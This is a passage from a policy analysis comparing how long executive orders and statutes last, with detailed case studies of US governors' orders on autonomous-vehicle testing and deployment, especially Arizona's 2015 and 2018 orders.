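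They suspect that part of the problem is that orders are not independent of each other. One order often revokes several, and some orders form chains in which each amends the last, so revoking the original means revoking them all. A standard survival model treats these as separate events. They instead asked only whether a president revoked an order in the next full term, which excludes most of the housekeeping revocations that happen decades later. As a result, their estimates cover only roughly the first one to seven years of an order's life.

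The records track documents, but what matters to a company or a road user is whether anyone acts on them, and no statistical method fixes that. Lowande later found that presidents often use orders more to claim credit than to change policy, according to Grossmann's *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?*, an introduction to an interview about Lowande's book. Such an order could survive for years without having done much.

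### Foster's model: weak groups get orders, strong groups get statutes

Statutes may outlast executive orders partly because the interest groups behind them are stronger. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, argues that groups with enough power to get a bill through Congress usually still have that power a few years later and can use it to defend the law. A weaker group may have to settle for an order from a sympathetic president, and when that president leaves, the group is still too weak to protect it. Orders would then not last as long as statutes even if the two were equally hard to revoke.

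Foster's model puts policy on a line, with the current policy at 0 and more left-wing policies at negative numbers. Group L wants to move policy left, group R wants to move it right, and both spend resources on shifting what politicians want. Congress can move policy any distance by passing a law, if the president will sign it. If Congress does not act, the president can move policy alone, but only up to a distance d from the starting point, because existing law gives presidents limited discretion. The game then repeats under a second president, who shares Congress's more right-wing preferences. Foster chose this sequence because it is the hardest one for a left-wing policy to survive.

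In a simplified example, group R spends nothing and orders can move policy by at most d = 1. Congress and the second president both start out wanting policy at 0, while the first president wants it at -3. Group L has an influence of 0.2, meaning that it can move every politician's preferred policy 0.2 to the left. Congress then wants -0.2. The first president can move policy much further left alone, and so signs an order that moves it to -1, the legal limit.

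Policy under the second president depends on group L's influence by then. If its influence is still 0.2, the new president and Congress both want -0.2, and policy returns from -1 to -0.2. But the order may have made the group stronger, for example by letting its members earn money to spend on lobbying. If its influence has risen to 1, the new president and Congress both want -1 and leave policy there.

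| Group L's influence at first | What happens under the first president | Group L's influence later | Policy under the second president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Order moves policy to -1 | 0.2 | Returns to -0.2 |
| 0.2 | Order moves policy to -1 | 1 | Stays at -1 |
| 1.5 | Statute moves policy to -1.5 | 1.5 | Stays at -1.5 |

In the last row, group L is strong enough to make Congress want a bigger change than the president could order, so the group gets a statute. The statute survives because the group is still strong. Nothing in the example makes a statute legally harder to repeal.

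Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* for the way a policy changes the power of the people it affects. Foster represents its strength by a number, β. In the simplest version of his formula, group L's later influence in the example is 0.2 + β, so the order holds if β is 0.8. Foster's definition of persistence is slightly stricter because it requires policy to move further left under the second president, which needs a β above 0.8. In the full model, group R also has resources and loses some of them when policy moves away from it, which makes it easier for an order to last.

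The model implies that Congress never reverses a statute, but Foster acknowledges that real legislatures sometimes do. He also accepts that statutes may be legally harder to undo, so the selection effect adds to the usual explanation. The model cannot show how much of the gap each one accounts for. A bigger difficulty is that a group's strength is hard to measure except by what it won, so if an order survives, one can always decide afterwards that its supporters must have been strong.

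### Cannabis as a test case

Foster applies the model to cannabis, which was illegal under federal law throughout. In 2009 Obama's Justice Department issued a memo giving low priority to cases against people involved in medical cannabis. Voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational use in 2012. The department could have sued to block the new state laws or sent in federal drug agents, but it issued another memo that left most enforcement to the states. A legal industry grew, bringing Colorado jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue, and lobbying by supporters of legalisation increased sharply.

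In January 2018 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded the memos. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, responded by holding up 20 Justice Department nominees over three months, until he received a promise that the department would leave his state's industry alone. By January 2020 federal prosecutors had not visibly resumed cases against conduct that the memos had protected.

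The case fits the model well, including Gardner's change of position. But voters in two states had legalised the drug before the later memo appeared, and public opinion was already moving. The industry might have become powerful enough to protect itself with less federal help. Foster also chose the case because it fits, so it cannot show how often orders create their own defenders. For comparison, he uses the "Mexico City policy", a ban on US funding for foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Since Reagan introduced it, Democratic presidents have rescinded it and Republican presidents have reinstated it, apparently because a few years of the policy do little to change the power of either side.

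Sessions formally ended the cannabis policy in 2018, and a study of revocations would have counted it as revoked. Reagan's 360 obsolete orders had the opposite problem, since they remained formally in effect after they had stopped mattering.

Foster also offers another explanation for Thrower's finding on divided government. A president whose party controls Congress can pass major policies as laws and may use orders mainly to carry out those laws, which makes the orders obvious targets for a successor from the other party. A president who faces a hostile Congress has to use orders for more policies, and may choose the policies most likely to gain supporters. Those orders would last longer because of that support, even if they were no more moderate. Thrower's data cannot easily separate the two explanations, because both would produce the same pattern.

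### Agencies that expect an order to be short-lived

An order that officials expect to disappear may accomplish less while it is in force. Turner (2021), in *Policy Durability, Agency Capacity, and Executive Unilateralism*, explains this with a formal model. Carrying out a policy well takes effort that is worthwhile only if the policy lasts, so officials have less reason to invest in orders if orders are less durable than legislation. A president who needs an agency to do a good job therefore has a reason to compromise with Congress on a law. That reason is stronger when the agency is more capable, because there is more good work to lose, and when officials expect orders to be less durable relative to statutes.

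Suppose an agency could spend $10 million on a facility for testing driverless cars, and the tests would be worth $4 million a year. The facility would take two and a half years to pay for itself. An agency acting under a statute might build it, but one acting under an executive order issued 18 months before an election might reasonably write a report instead. If the order were then revoked, people would cite its thin results as a reason not to miss it, even though the agency had held back because it expected the order to be revoked.

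Turner's paper presents a model but no data. The nearest empirical evidence comes from *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, a study of how agencies responded to 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004. Agencies were more likely to comply when the instructions were specific and when they had the capacity to follow them. Agencies better insulated from presidential control were less responsive to orders drafted without their input. The study does not test whether officials work less hard on policies they expect to be short-lived, so Turner's central claim remains plausible but largely untested.

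The effect could also run the other way. An official who believes in a policy and expects the next president to cancel it might work faster to finish contracts and publish standards that would outlast a revocation.

### Survival studies of statutes and federal programmes

Statutes change more often than their reputation suggests. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied significant US laws to find out why Congress amends them. They found that laws lasted longer without amendment when a strong, unified coalition had passed them, and were more likely to be amended if they had passed under divided government or amid disagreement between the House and Senate.

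This is the opposite of Thrower's finding that orders last longer when the president signed them under divided government. Both findings can be true, because a president acting alone can make an order milder to avoid trouble, while a law written by people who disagree may contain awkward bargains that either side will want to reopen once it has the votes. A unified majority can also write a law that is hard to change later. A bipartisan compromise may be the only kind of AI statute that can pass and also the kind that Congress is most likely to amend.

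Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress commonly restructures or ends federal programmes, and does so most when its partisan make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and that programme deaths spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said they estimated a 4 to 5% chance each year that a programme would change fundamentally or die during its first decade. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of new programmes would do so within ten years.

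The longest estimate is for policies that voters decide directly. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a post on state referendums, puts their half-life at about 50 years, meaning that half would still be in place after that time. The risk of repeal is much lower after the first few decades.

It is tempting to line these numbers up against the ones for orders:

| Source | What it follows | What counts as an ending | Result |
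|---|---|---|---|
| Lowande and Poznansky | Nearly 6,500 executive orders, 1937–2021 | Formal revocation | About 25% revoked |
| *Between Two Fires* | 2,951 non-ceremonial orders, 1955–2013 | Revocation, or full replacement by a later order | 32.9% revoked, or about 1.1% in an average year |
| Berry and colleagues | Federal programmes created 1971–2003 | Restructuring or termination | 4–5% a year in the first decade, as Patashnik reports it |
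| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant laws | Amendment | More amendment after divided government |
| *How long do policy changes matter?* | Policies put to state referendums | The policy is no longer in place | Half-life of about 50 years |

Almost nobody who works on this subject believes that orders are the safer choice, although they appear about four times as durable as federal programmes in the table. If presidents kept revoking 1.1% of orders every year, the half-life of an order would be about 63 years, longer than that of a policy decided by referendum.

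The figures differ so much partly because the studies count different things as an ending. Berry and colleagues count merging a programme into another as a change, whereas an order that a president has amended until little is left of it does not count as revoked. The studies also cover different ages. The 4 to 5% covers a programme's first ten years, when it is most vulnerable, while the 1.1% averages over orders of every age, including long-forgotten ones.

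The most important difference between the studies is what they cover. Federal programmes have budgets that some people would rather spend on something else. Maltzman and Shipan looked only at significant laws, while most executive orders are routine. A fair comparison would pair an order with a statute on the same subject, with similar backing and opposition, and follow what happened to the policy. Lowande and Poznansky note that nobody had explicitly compared the durability of policies made by legislatures and by executives. Such a comparison would be difficult because, in Foster's model, the policies that become statutes had stronger backers to begin with.

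### What average orders reveal about orders on AI and AVs

AI orders generally fall in the mutable category because presidents use them to give agencies tasks and deadlines or to set up committees. Presidents revoked 30% of mutable orders, so the 75% survival rate is the wrong starting point for an AI order. AI orders also attract attention, and in *Between Two Fires*, Thrower found that longer orders and orders on prominent subjects were more likely to be changed. A company assessing whether a particular AI order will survive should therefore consider who might win the next election and whether Congress would support that person.

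Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, although an ordinary order has well under a 20% chance of being revoked in the next term, even when the new president is from the other party. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed, which by Thrower's finding should have slightly improved the order's chance of surviving. One case doesn't refute an average, and events with a 15% chance happen fairly often. But there have been too few national AI orders to estimate a separate survival rate for them, so nobody can say whether the 2023 order's early revocation was unusual or typical for AI orders.

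Thrower's data stop in 2013 and Lowande and Poznansky's in January 2021, so neither study includes the mass revocation of January 2025. Trump signed 220 orders in his whole first term and 217 in roughly the first ten months of his second. If presidents now sign many more orders on contested subjects and revoke their predecessors' orders in bulk on the first day, the historical revocation rates will be too low for current orders.

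A more basic limitation for AVs is that the studies cover only presidents, while most orders about driverless cars have come from governors, who often face part-time legislatures. Thrower's mechanisms may well apply to governors, since a new governor from the other party also has a reason to revoke orders, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages. The studies also have no category for codification, which is how Arizona's second AV order ended.

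The research on irreversible outcomes is more useful as advice on drafting. A president who wanted an AI policy to last could order a physical change, such as reserving federal land for data centres, because a successor would inherit whatever was built there, whereas an order to study suitable sites would produce only a report. Releasing government data for training models would also be hard to undo. Safety requirements, such as a duty to report test results, are harder to protect because officials must enforce them every year.

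Foster does not discuss AI or cars, but his model also suggests that permissive orders would tend to outlast restrictive ones, whichever made the roads safer. A state that allows robotaxis soon has companies with depots and employees there, as well as passengers who like the service. All of them have a reason to object if a new governor tries to withdraw permission. Safety rules mostly benefit pedestrians who never know that a rule saved them and do not lobby to keep it. Companies that sell testing and auditing services might lobby for the rules instead, which could offset this difference if that industry becomes large.

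## Comparing states: which used orders for autonomous vehicles and what became of them

Governors have signed so few executive orders on autonomous vehicles that nearly every one can be traced. By June 2018, governors had signed them in ten states: Arizona, Delaware, Hawaii, Idaho, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Ohio, Washington and Wisconsin. No later governor seems to have cancelled one to reverse its policy. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the ten states' orders mainly set up a committee, and by 2024 the longest-lived testing order covered only one company's cars.

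### From the count of 2018 to the map of 2026

NCHRP counted 29 states and Washington, D.C. with AV legislation in June 2018, and "another 10" with orders. Maine, Washington and Wisconsin had both, so 36 states had legislation or an order, and seven of those had only an order. All three appear among the 29 in a National Conference of State Legislatures list that Nowakowski and Henneman (2019) reproduced for Montana's legislature in *Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*.

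The 2026 count of 43 states with AV legislation includes laws that merely define terms or commission a study, so it is more useful to ask what each state lets companies do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, keeps a state-by-state summary, IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026). In July 2026 it listed 28 states that allowed some kind of deployment, meaning use beyond testing. Eight states allowed only testing, and 14 had no specific rules. Sorting the states by what they had done in 2018 gives this:

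| Position in June 2018 | States | Deployment in July 2026 | Testing only | No specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation and no order | 26 | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| An order, with or without legislation | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 14 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Of the ten states that used executive orders for autonomous vehicles, only Arizona now allows their deployment. States that had done nothing by 2018 were more likely to allow it.

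An executive order may reduce the pressure on legislators to pass a deployment law, because announcing that the state welcomes self-driving cars gives the industry part of what it wanted. But it is at least as likely that governors signed orders in states where a deployment law would have struggled anyway. The table can't show which explanation is right. Arizona is a counterexample to the idea that orders hold deployment back, since driverless taxis were already running there before the legislature acted. The table measures what states permit, and a more permissive state does not necessarily have safer roads.

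The categories are rough. Louisiana's permission covers only commercial vehicles, and Virginia's covers only a pilot of driverless trucks that carry crash cushions to protect road workers. IIHS lists no specific rules in Connecticut, Illinois or Minnesota, but *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a report for Connecticut's legislature, lists a testing statute in Connecticut and orders that cover testing in the other two. Moving all three into the "testing only" column would change the pattern little.

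### What each governor ordered

The table below adds an eleventh order, which the governor of Illinois signed four months after the 2018 count.

| State and date | Governor | What the order did | What had become of it by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, August 2015 | Doug Ducey (Republican) | Told agencies to support testing and operation | A second order followed in 2018 and a statute in 2021 |
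| Massachusetts, October 2016 | Charlie Baker (Republican) | Set up a testing process and a working group | In force under a Democratic governor |
| Washington, June 2017 | Jay Inslee (Democrat) | Set conditions for testing and created a work group | Statutes of 2018, 2020 and 2021 took over much of the subject |
| Hawaii, November 2017 | David Ige (Democrat) | Told agencies to work with companies on testing | Agency rules now require a testing permit |
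| Ohio, May 2018 | John Kasich (Republican) | Authorised testing under conditions | A Republican successor renewed the programme in 2019 |
| Illinois, October 2018 | Bruce Rauner (Republican) | Set up registration for testing | In force under a Democratic governor |
| Wisconsin, May 2017 | Scott Walker (Republican) | Created a steering committee | No specific rules on testing or deployment |
| Delaware, September 2017 | John Carney (Democrat) | Created an advisory council | No specific rules on testing or deployment |
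| Idaho, January 2018 | Butch Otter (Republican) | Created a committee | No specific rules on testing or deployment |
| Maine, January 2018 | Paul LePage (Republican) | Created an advisory committee | Agency rules now govern testing |
| Minnesota, March 2018 | Mark Dayton (Democrat) | Created an advisory council | A Democratic successor issued a new order in 2019, still in force |

Counting formal revocations would make these orders look much more alike than they are. Massachusetts still runs its testing under its 2016 order. Delaware's order created a council with a 2018 deadline, so it hardly matters now whether anyone has formally revoked that order.

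### Orders on testing

Governor Baker signed Massachusetts Order 572 on October 20, 2016, alongside a similar order by the mayor of Boston. A company that wants to test autonomous vehicles must describe its safety plan and testing experience in an application to the state transport department. It must also sign an agreement with the department and any affected town or agency, and keep a licensed driver in the vehicle. The department had its first application form and agreement ready in November, less than six weeks after the signing.

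The state still presents the order as its framework on an official page, *Learn about automated driving systems in Massachusetts*. Baker's Democratic successor, Maura Healey, took office in January 2023 and has left the order in place, and it is now ten years old. By 2017 two companies were testing under it. In 2024 only Motional was, with permission to drive within Boston on roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles an hour. The order has probably lasted partly because it has caused little trouble. The working group it created, which included legislators, met ten times and delivered its report, but eight years later the state still has no deployment law.

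An order can nevertheless support demanding conditions, as it does in Massachusetts. Smith reports that testers there need $10 million of umbrella insurance on top of several smaller policies, twice the $5 million that California requires. No state sets a minimum above $10 million. Companies accept these terms by signing an agreement, so the department does not need a new statute for each one. This method depends on companies wanting the state's approval, so it would be much weaker against a company that thought it could legally drive without it.

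Governor Kasich signed Ohio's testing order on May 9, 2018, 52 days after the death in Tempe. According to Insurance Journal's *Kasich Order Opens Ohio Roads to Smart Vehicle Testing* (2018), each test car had to have a designated operator who worked for the company, held a driving licence, monitored the vehicle at all times and reported any accident. Companies also had to register with DriveOhio, the state's office for vehicle technology, and summarise their approach to safety.

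Ohio's order also lets the governor pause testing if there is evidence that the technology is unsafe, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Regulations and Committee*. This is quicker than looking for a suitable law after a crash. It is less clear whether the pause would hold against a company that refused to stop, because the governor gave himself the power and a court might ask which statute supports it. Most companies would probably comply, since defying a governor after a fatal crash would bring terrible publicity.

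Kasich left office in January 2019. His successor, Mike DeWine, also a Republican, signed an order that October renewing DriveOhio and telling departments to plan for communications technology in the state's own vehicles. "It really just restates Ohio's commitment to smart technology," DeWine said (*Ohio Gov. Mike DeWine Renews Self-Driving Car Initiative*, 2019). A survival study could count this as the end of the older order or as its continuation, but continuation is clearly more accurate. Results on the road have been modest. In September 2026 a small fleet of autonomous cars and trucks was testing in Ohio, but the state's first fully driverless deployments were still confined to private or semi-private property (Ford, 2026, *Self-Driving Trucks Are Now Cruising Ohio Roads in First Driverless Tests*).

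Washington State moved from an order to statutes in stages. Inslee's 2017 order created a work group and set requirements for test vehicles. In 2018 the legislature had the state's transport commission convene its own work group, and in 2020 legislators passed minimum requirements for testing, about three years after the order had set usable ones. The state has still not moved beyond testing.

### Orders that set up committees

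In most cases, nobody acted on the advice of committees created by executive order. Such an order is fulfilled once the committee reports, but whether anybody acts on the advice is a better test of it.

Governor Carney gave Delaware's 19-member council a year to study economic development, privacy, road networks and safety, and to report to him and the legislature by September 2018, according to Delaware News' *Governor Carney Signs Executive Order to Establish Advisory Council* (2017). In 2025 Delaware legislators were still carrying AV bills over to the next session. Idaho's committee had a broader mandate to support testing and deployment and to address licensing, insurance and liability. Its 2018 report encouraged the legislature to pass a law allowing testing and deployment, but in July 2026 Idaho had no specific rules on either.

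Maine and Minnesota got further. Maine's transport department now has rules that let a company test once the state approves its application and the company shows $5 million of liability insurance. In Minnesota, Governor Tim Walz replaced Dayton's order with his own in 2019. According to Smith, Walz's order is the basis for testing and demonstration projects that the state transport department runs. The department can run its own projects without much new legal authority, which may be why an order has been enough.

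Some of these committees may have been worth having even where nothing followed. A state that studies driverless cars and decides to wait has made a choice, and Delaware lost little by waiting if companies had no plans to go there. But a governor's creation of a council should count for very little in a comparison of adoption times, because the public still has to wait for rules.

### How long Nevada and California took

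Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011, which allowed them to operate and required operators to hold a special endorsement on their driving licence. Its motor vehicle department licensed Google's first test car in May 2012, a little over a year after legislators introduced the bill. Although Nevada's legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, it set conditions for human operators during tests in 2013, authorised fully autonomous taxis and ride services in 2017, exempted fully autonomous vehicles from some regulations in 2021, and passed another autonomous vehicle law in 2025.

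California was much slower, because its legislature left the rules to the DMV and the DMV dealt with testing and driverless cars separately.

| Date | Step | Days since the statute |
|---|---|---|
| September 25, 2012 | The state passes the statute | 0 |
| May 19, 2014 | The DMV adopts testing rules | 601 |
| September 16, 2014 | Testing rules take effect | 721 |
| December 16, 2015 | The DMV issues a first draft of rules for public use | 1,177 |
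| September 30, 2016 | The DMV issues a revised draft | 1,466 |
| March 10, 2017 | Formal rulemaking on driverless cars begins | 1,627 |
| April 2, 2018 | Driverless rules take effect | 2,015 |

The formal rulemaking, usually blamed for delay, took only 388 of the 2,015 days. Before that, the DMV spent more time on testing rules, drafts and workshops. That work changed the rules. The 2015 draft required a driver behind the wheel of every car, and some commenters objected that this would hold back the technology and deny disabled people the independence it promised. The 2016 draft dropped the requirement. It also made the manufacturer of a fully driverless car responsible for obeying traffic laws while the system is in control.

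California legislators tried to go faster in February 2016 with a bill that would have allowed cars with no driver, steering wheel or pedals on public roads, but it died in committee that May. The DMV already had its power from the 2012 statute and needed no further vote.

The closest comparison between an order and a statute is of testing rules that require a human driver. Massachusetts had a working process under its order in less than six weeks, while California took 721 days under its statute, at least seventeen times as long. This gap overstates what companies gained from the order. California's legislature found in 2012 that the state did not then prohibit or specifically regulate autonomous vehicles, and its statute let existing operation continue under certain conditions while the DMV wrote its rules, so Google did not have to take its cars off the road for two years. Testing with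 a licensed driver was probably also legal already in many states that later "opened their roads" by order. The main legal effect of those orders was to add conditions, and in practice they served mainly as advertising.

Delegation has also led to lawsuits in California. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV in August 2026 over new state regulations. An executive order that only welcomes testing gives opponents less to challenge in court.

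### Why governors chose orders

A legislature that wouldn't pass a law can explain the governor's order in only some of the ten states. In Massachusetts, Minnesota, Maine and Washington, the other party controlled at least one house when the governor signed. In the other six, the governor's own party controlled both houses. Ducey could have asked a Republican legislature for a law in 2015, and Carney a Democratic one in 2017.

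These six governors may have chosen orders because they were quick to issue, or because they did not yet know what a law should contain, in which case forming a committee was reasonable. Companies were also choosing where to test, and a governor can use a signing ceremony to show them that the state is interested.

Sellers (2017) studied when governors use orders instead of statutes to protect lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Its conclusions may not apply to autonomous vehicles. Governors' orders against discrimination typically protect state employees, whom the governor already supervises, so an order can achieve a good deal by itself. A governor has much less power over private AV companies. Voters also have strong and fairly settled views on LGBT rights, and a governor may sign or cancel such an order mainly to please them. Few voters chose a governor in 2018 because of self-driving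 cars, so a successor gained little by cancelling an AV order. That could change as driverless trucks and taxis start to threaten jobs.

Thrower found that presidents' orders last longer when signed under divided government, and if the same holds for governors, their AV orders should show it. All four AV orders signed under divided government have led to a statute, agency rule or order that is still in force, compared with three of the other six. Even if divided government made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in six, so it is weak support at best.

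### How the policies spread

Eight of the ten orders came between May 2017 and May 2018, which suggests that governors were watching each other. Political scientists call this spread *policy diffusion* and usually try to distinguish learning, where a state copies what seems to work elsewhere, from competition, where it copies a rival to avoid losing business.

*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) tested these explanations with interviews and a dyadic analysis, which compares pairs of states to find what makes one adopt policies like the other's. The study found substantial evidence that states learned from each other, with help from intergovernmental organisations and the private sector. The private sector's role makes the result harder to interpret, because a company that, for its own reasons, persuaded five legislatures to pass similar bills would produce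 much the same pattern as five legislatures learning from each other.

In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues checked the laws each state passed between 2010 and 2023 for provisions on six topics: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and privacy. Only California had all six. The ten states that used orders had covered 1.1 topics on average, compared with 2.4 for the other forty. The data are patchy: Nebraska scores zero although its legislature had acted by 2018. Still, this is further evidence that states that used orders have legislated less.

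The researchers also argue that states compete for AV companies, which gives the companies leverage to win favourable rules. Uber's move from San Francisco to Arizona after its dispute with the California DMV in late 2016 is a good example. This competition should encourage governors to issue permissive orders, since they can respond within days to a company's complaint about a neighbouring state. It gives them much less reason to issue strict ones.

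Studies that draw on databases of laws can miss most of this. Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii and Idaho all score zero in the 2010–2023 data, although all but Alaska had governors' orders and Hawaii's order led to testing rules. A researcher comparing how fast orders and statutes spread would need to add the orders by hand, and the eleven orders would be a small sample to analyse.

### Party, lobbying and small numbers

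Six of the ten governors who issued AV orders were Republicans and four were Democrats. Party does not always predict who favours restrictions either. Governing's *States Move Swiftly to Regulate Self-Driving Cars as Technology Advances* (2025) reports that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have required a driver in every commercial vehicle running on an automated system. Party probably matters more to deployment laws, because unions have more influence over Democratic legislators, and several of the states that issued orders but have not moved beyond testing have Democratic legislatures.

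Lobbying could explain much of the gap between the order states and the rest. Unions tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, helped stall bills to broaden AV use in at least eight states in 2026, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). The Teamsters want a human operator and a right for towns to set their own rules. Industry groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for the other side. Where unions can block a bill, an order may be all that a sympathetic governor can offer. The state would then count as one where an order led nowhere, though the cause would be union opposition rather than the order.

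There are also too few cases to show that AV orders last. Only Massachusetts and Illinois clearly had a testing order still in use after the governorship changed party. The governorships of Wisconsin and Maine also changed party, in January 2019, but their orders had set up committees that a new governor had little reason to oppose. Even if each of the four orders had a one-in-four chance of being reversed, all four would have survived about a third of the time.

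Ohio Governor DeWine cannot run for a third consecutive term, so a new governor will take over the state's testing programme in January 2027 and could change it by executive order.

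## Arizona's orders, from the 2015 permission to the 2021 statute

Arizona is the only state where a governor's order on autonomous vehicles led to a commercial driverless industry and then to a statute that permits it. Governor Doug Ducey signed one order in 2015 and a more detailed one in 2018. Together they set the state's policy for 2,038 days before he signed House Bill 2813 on March 24, 2021. The statute kept nearly all of the 2018 order's safety conditions but made it harder for the state to stop an unsafe car.

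### The 2015 order and its committee

Ducey signed Order 2015-09 on August 25, 2015, the day he appeared in Tucson to promote a research partnership between Uber and the University of Arizona. He told agencies to support testing, encouraged universities to run pilot programmes, and let the state transport department add rules to support the technology. The main safety condition was that an employee, contractor or other authorised person with a US driving licence had to monitor and operate the car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Companies did not have to report on their test drives.

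It was never clear how much that condition required. In 2018 the governor's office said the order had required an operator behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle. But *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel* (Randazzo, 2018) reported that Waymo, Google's sister company, was already running cars in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel before Ducey changed the order. Either a person could "monitor" a car without sitting at the wheel, or the state did not enforce the condition.

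The order also created the Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. Ducey named its members almost seven months later, in March 2016, according to Sonoran News' *Governor Doug Ducey appoints Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* (2016). All nine came from the governor's office, three state departments or the University of Arizona. Their job was to advise on how best to advance testing, so "oversight" was a misleading name. Kevin Biesty, a member from the transport department, said they were looking for regulations to remove, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*.

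The Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee first met on August 15, 2016, nearly a year after the order. Its *Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee Minutes* (2016) record a 42-minute meeting in which the state's transport director gave a presentation called "Autonomous Vehicles 101". Of the four members of the public who spoke, two offered help, one offered a briefing on Google, and one was worried about hackers. The committee agreed to meet in October and perhaps visit a Google site.

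The committee met in October, but nobody took minutes, according to ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018). The governor's office said members reviewed new federal guidelines there and that the committee had then "fulfilled its purpose". That is a fair reading, since the order asked only for advice on advancing testing. But in October 2017, more than two years after Ducey signed the order, a police lieutenant in Chandler, where Waymo was testing, said there was still "no protocol in place" for driverless vehicles.

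### Uber's move and the emails

Arizona's light rules attracted Uber's test cars in December 2016, after the company's dispute with the California DMV over testing permits. A truck brought three self-driving Volvos to the state Capitol, where Ducey welcomed them.

In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), dated December 22, the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised "no special permits or licensing required". Autonomous vehicles needed the same registration as any other vehicle, and nothing in state law prevented testing. The 2015 order was therefore mainly a promise that state officials would not obstruct testing. By March 2018, Uber had 40 test cars and 254 vehicle operators at its Tempe centre, according to federal crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

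Later that month The Guardian reported on emails between Uber and the governor's staff. In one, from August 2016, an Uber executive told Ducey's deputy chief of staff that the company would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive also asked for the name of "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could notify, according to 12 News, which obtained several dozen of the emails.

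VOA's *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber* describes other help from the governor's staff. They set up meetings, put Uber in touch with Phoenix officials while it was trying to get an airport ban lifted, and had the governor's office tweet a message Uber had suggested about its food delivery service. Uber invited a senior aide to work from its offices while in San Francisco, but the aide did not take up the offer.

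The Guardian claimed that Ducey and Uber had worked together to test in secret. Ducey's spokesman called any allegation of secret testing "100 percent false" and said the state had been very public about self-driving vehicles from the beginning. 12 News also found it hard to call the cars a secret, since Ducey had announced his policy a year earlier and Waymo's cars had been on the streets since April 2016. But announcing a policy does not notify the public of a particular test, and Uber began its tests that August without telling the public.

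The emails show access and favours, but no legal exemption for Uber's self-driving cars that its rivals lacked. They are more damaging as evidence of how little the state knew. Arizona's main notice seems to have been a message to an aide, and the minutes of that month's committee meeting do not mention Uber. After the Tempe death, 12 News, citing The New York Times, reported that Uber's cars were falling short of a target of 13 miles between driver interventions, while Waymo's averaged 5,600. Arizona did not require either company to report such figures.

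### The 2018 order, condition by condition

Ducey signed Order 2018-04 on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the Tempe death. Some later accounts, including Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix may get Tesla robotaxis an expert calls ‘completely defective’*, wrongly place it after the death. His chief of staff, Kirk Adams, explained that only one or two companies had been active in Arizona on a large scale in 2015 and that many more now wanted to test there. Federal regulators had also published new guidelines the previous September.

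A vehicle running without a human driver had to comply with federal law and safety standards. No binding federal standard then covered how well an automated system drives, so this condition mostly concerned the rest of the car. The Arizona Daily Star reported that companies also had to follow the federal guidelines, which are voluntary and cover matters such as detecting objects and avoiding crashes. Making them mandatory would have been a big change, but neither the governor's announcement, which Yuma News Now published, nor the summary in Digital Watch's *Arizona and California allow fully autonomous cars on public roads* includes this requirement.

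If the automated driving system failed, the car had to reach a reasonably safe state, for example by coming to a complete stop. This requirement helps when a sensor breaks or a computer crashes, but much less when the system misjudges what is in front of it, because the car does not detect the failure.

The car also had to obey all Arizona traffic laws and meet the usual requirements for title, registration and insurance. Police could cite the company that operated it. Ducey's aides said that if a driverless car negligently killed someone, the company would be responsible and could face criminal charges, but the state would not be liable.

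Before running cars without a person in them, a company had to send the transport department a written statement that the cars met these conditions. Companies already doing so had 60 days to file. The department did not have to test the car or assess the company's safety plan. Testing with a safety driver did not require a statement, so Uber would not have needed one for the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, even after the 60-day deadline.

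Ducey also told the state police, the Department of Public Safety, to write guidance for officers. The department finished the guidance, which was probably the order's most practical result, 74 days after he signed. The Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Law Enforcement Protocol for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) required each company to explain how to reach a support specialist whenever its cars were running, how to tell whether a car was driving itself, and how to move it off the road. Officers could email a traffic citation to the car's registered owner.

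Under the order, the transport director could "immediately issue a cease and desist letter" if a company had not filed its statement, according to Phoenix New Times' *Arizona Will No Longer Be the Wild West for Testing Self-Driving Cars*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations* also describes the state's broader power under the order to suspend or revoke permission if a company broke any applicable law.

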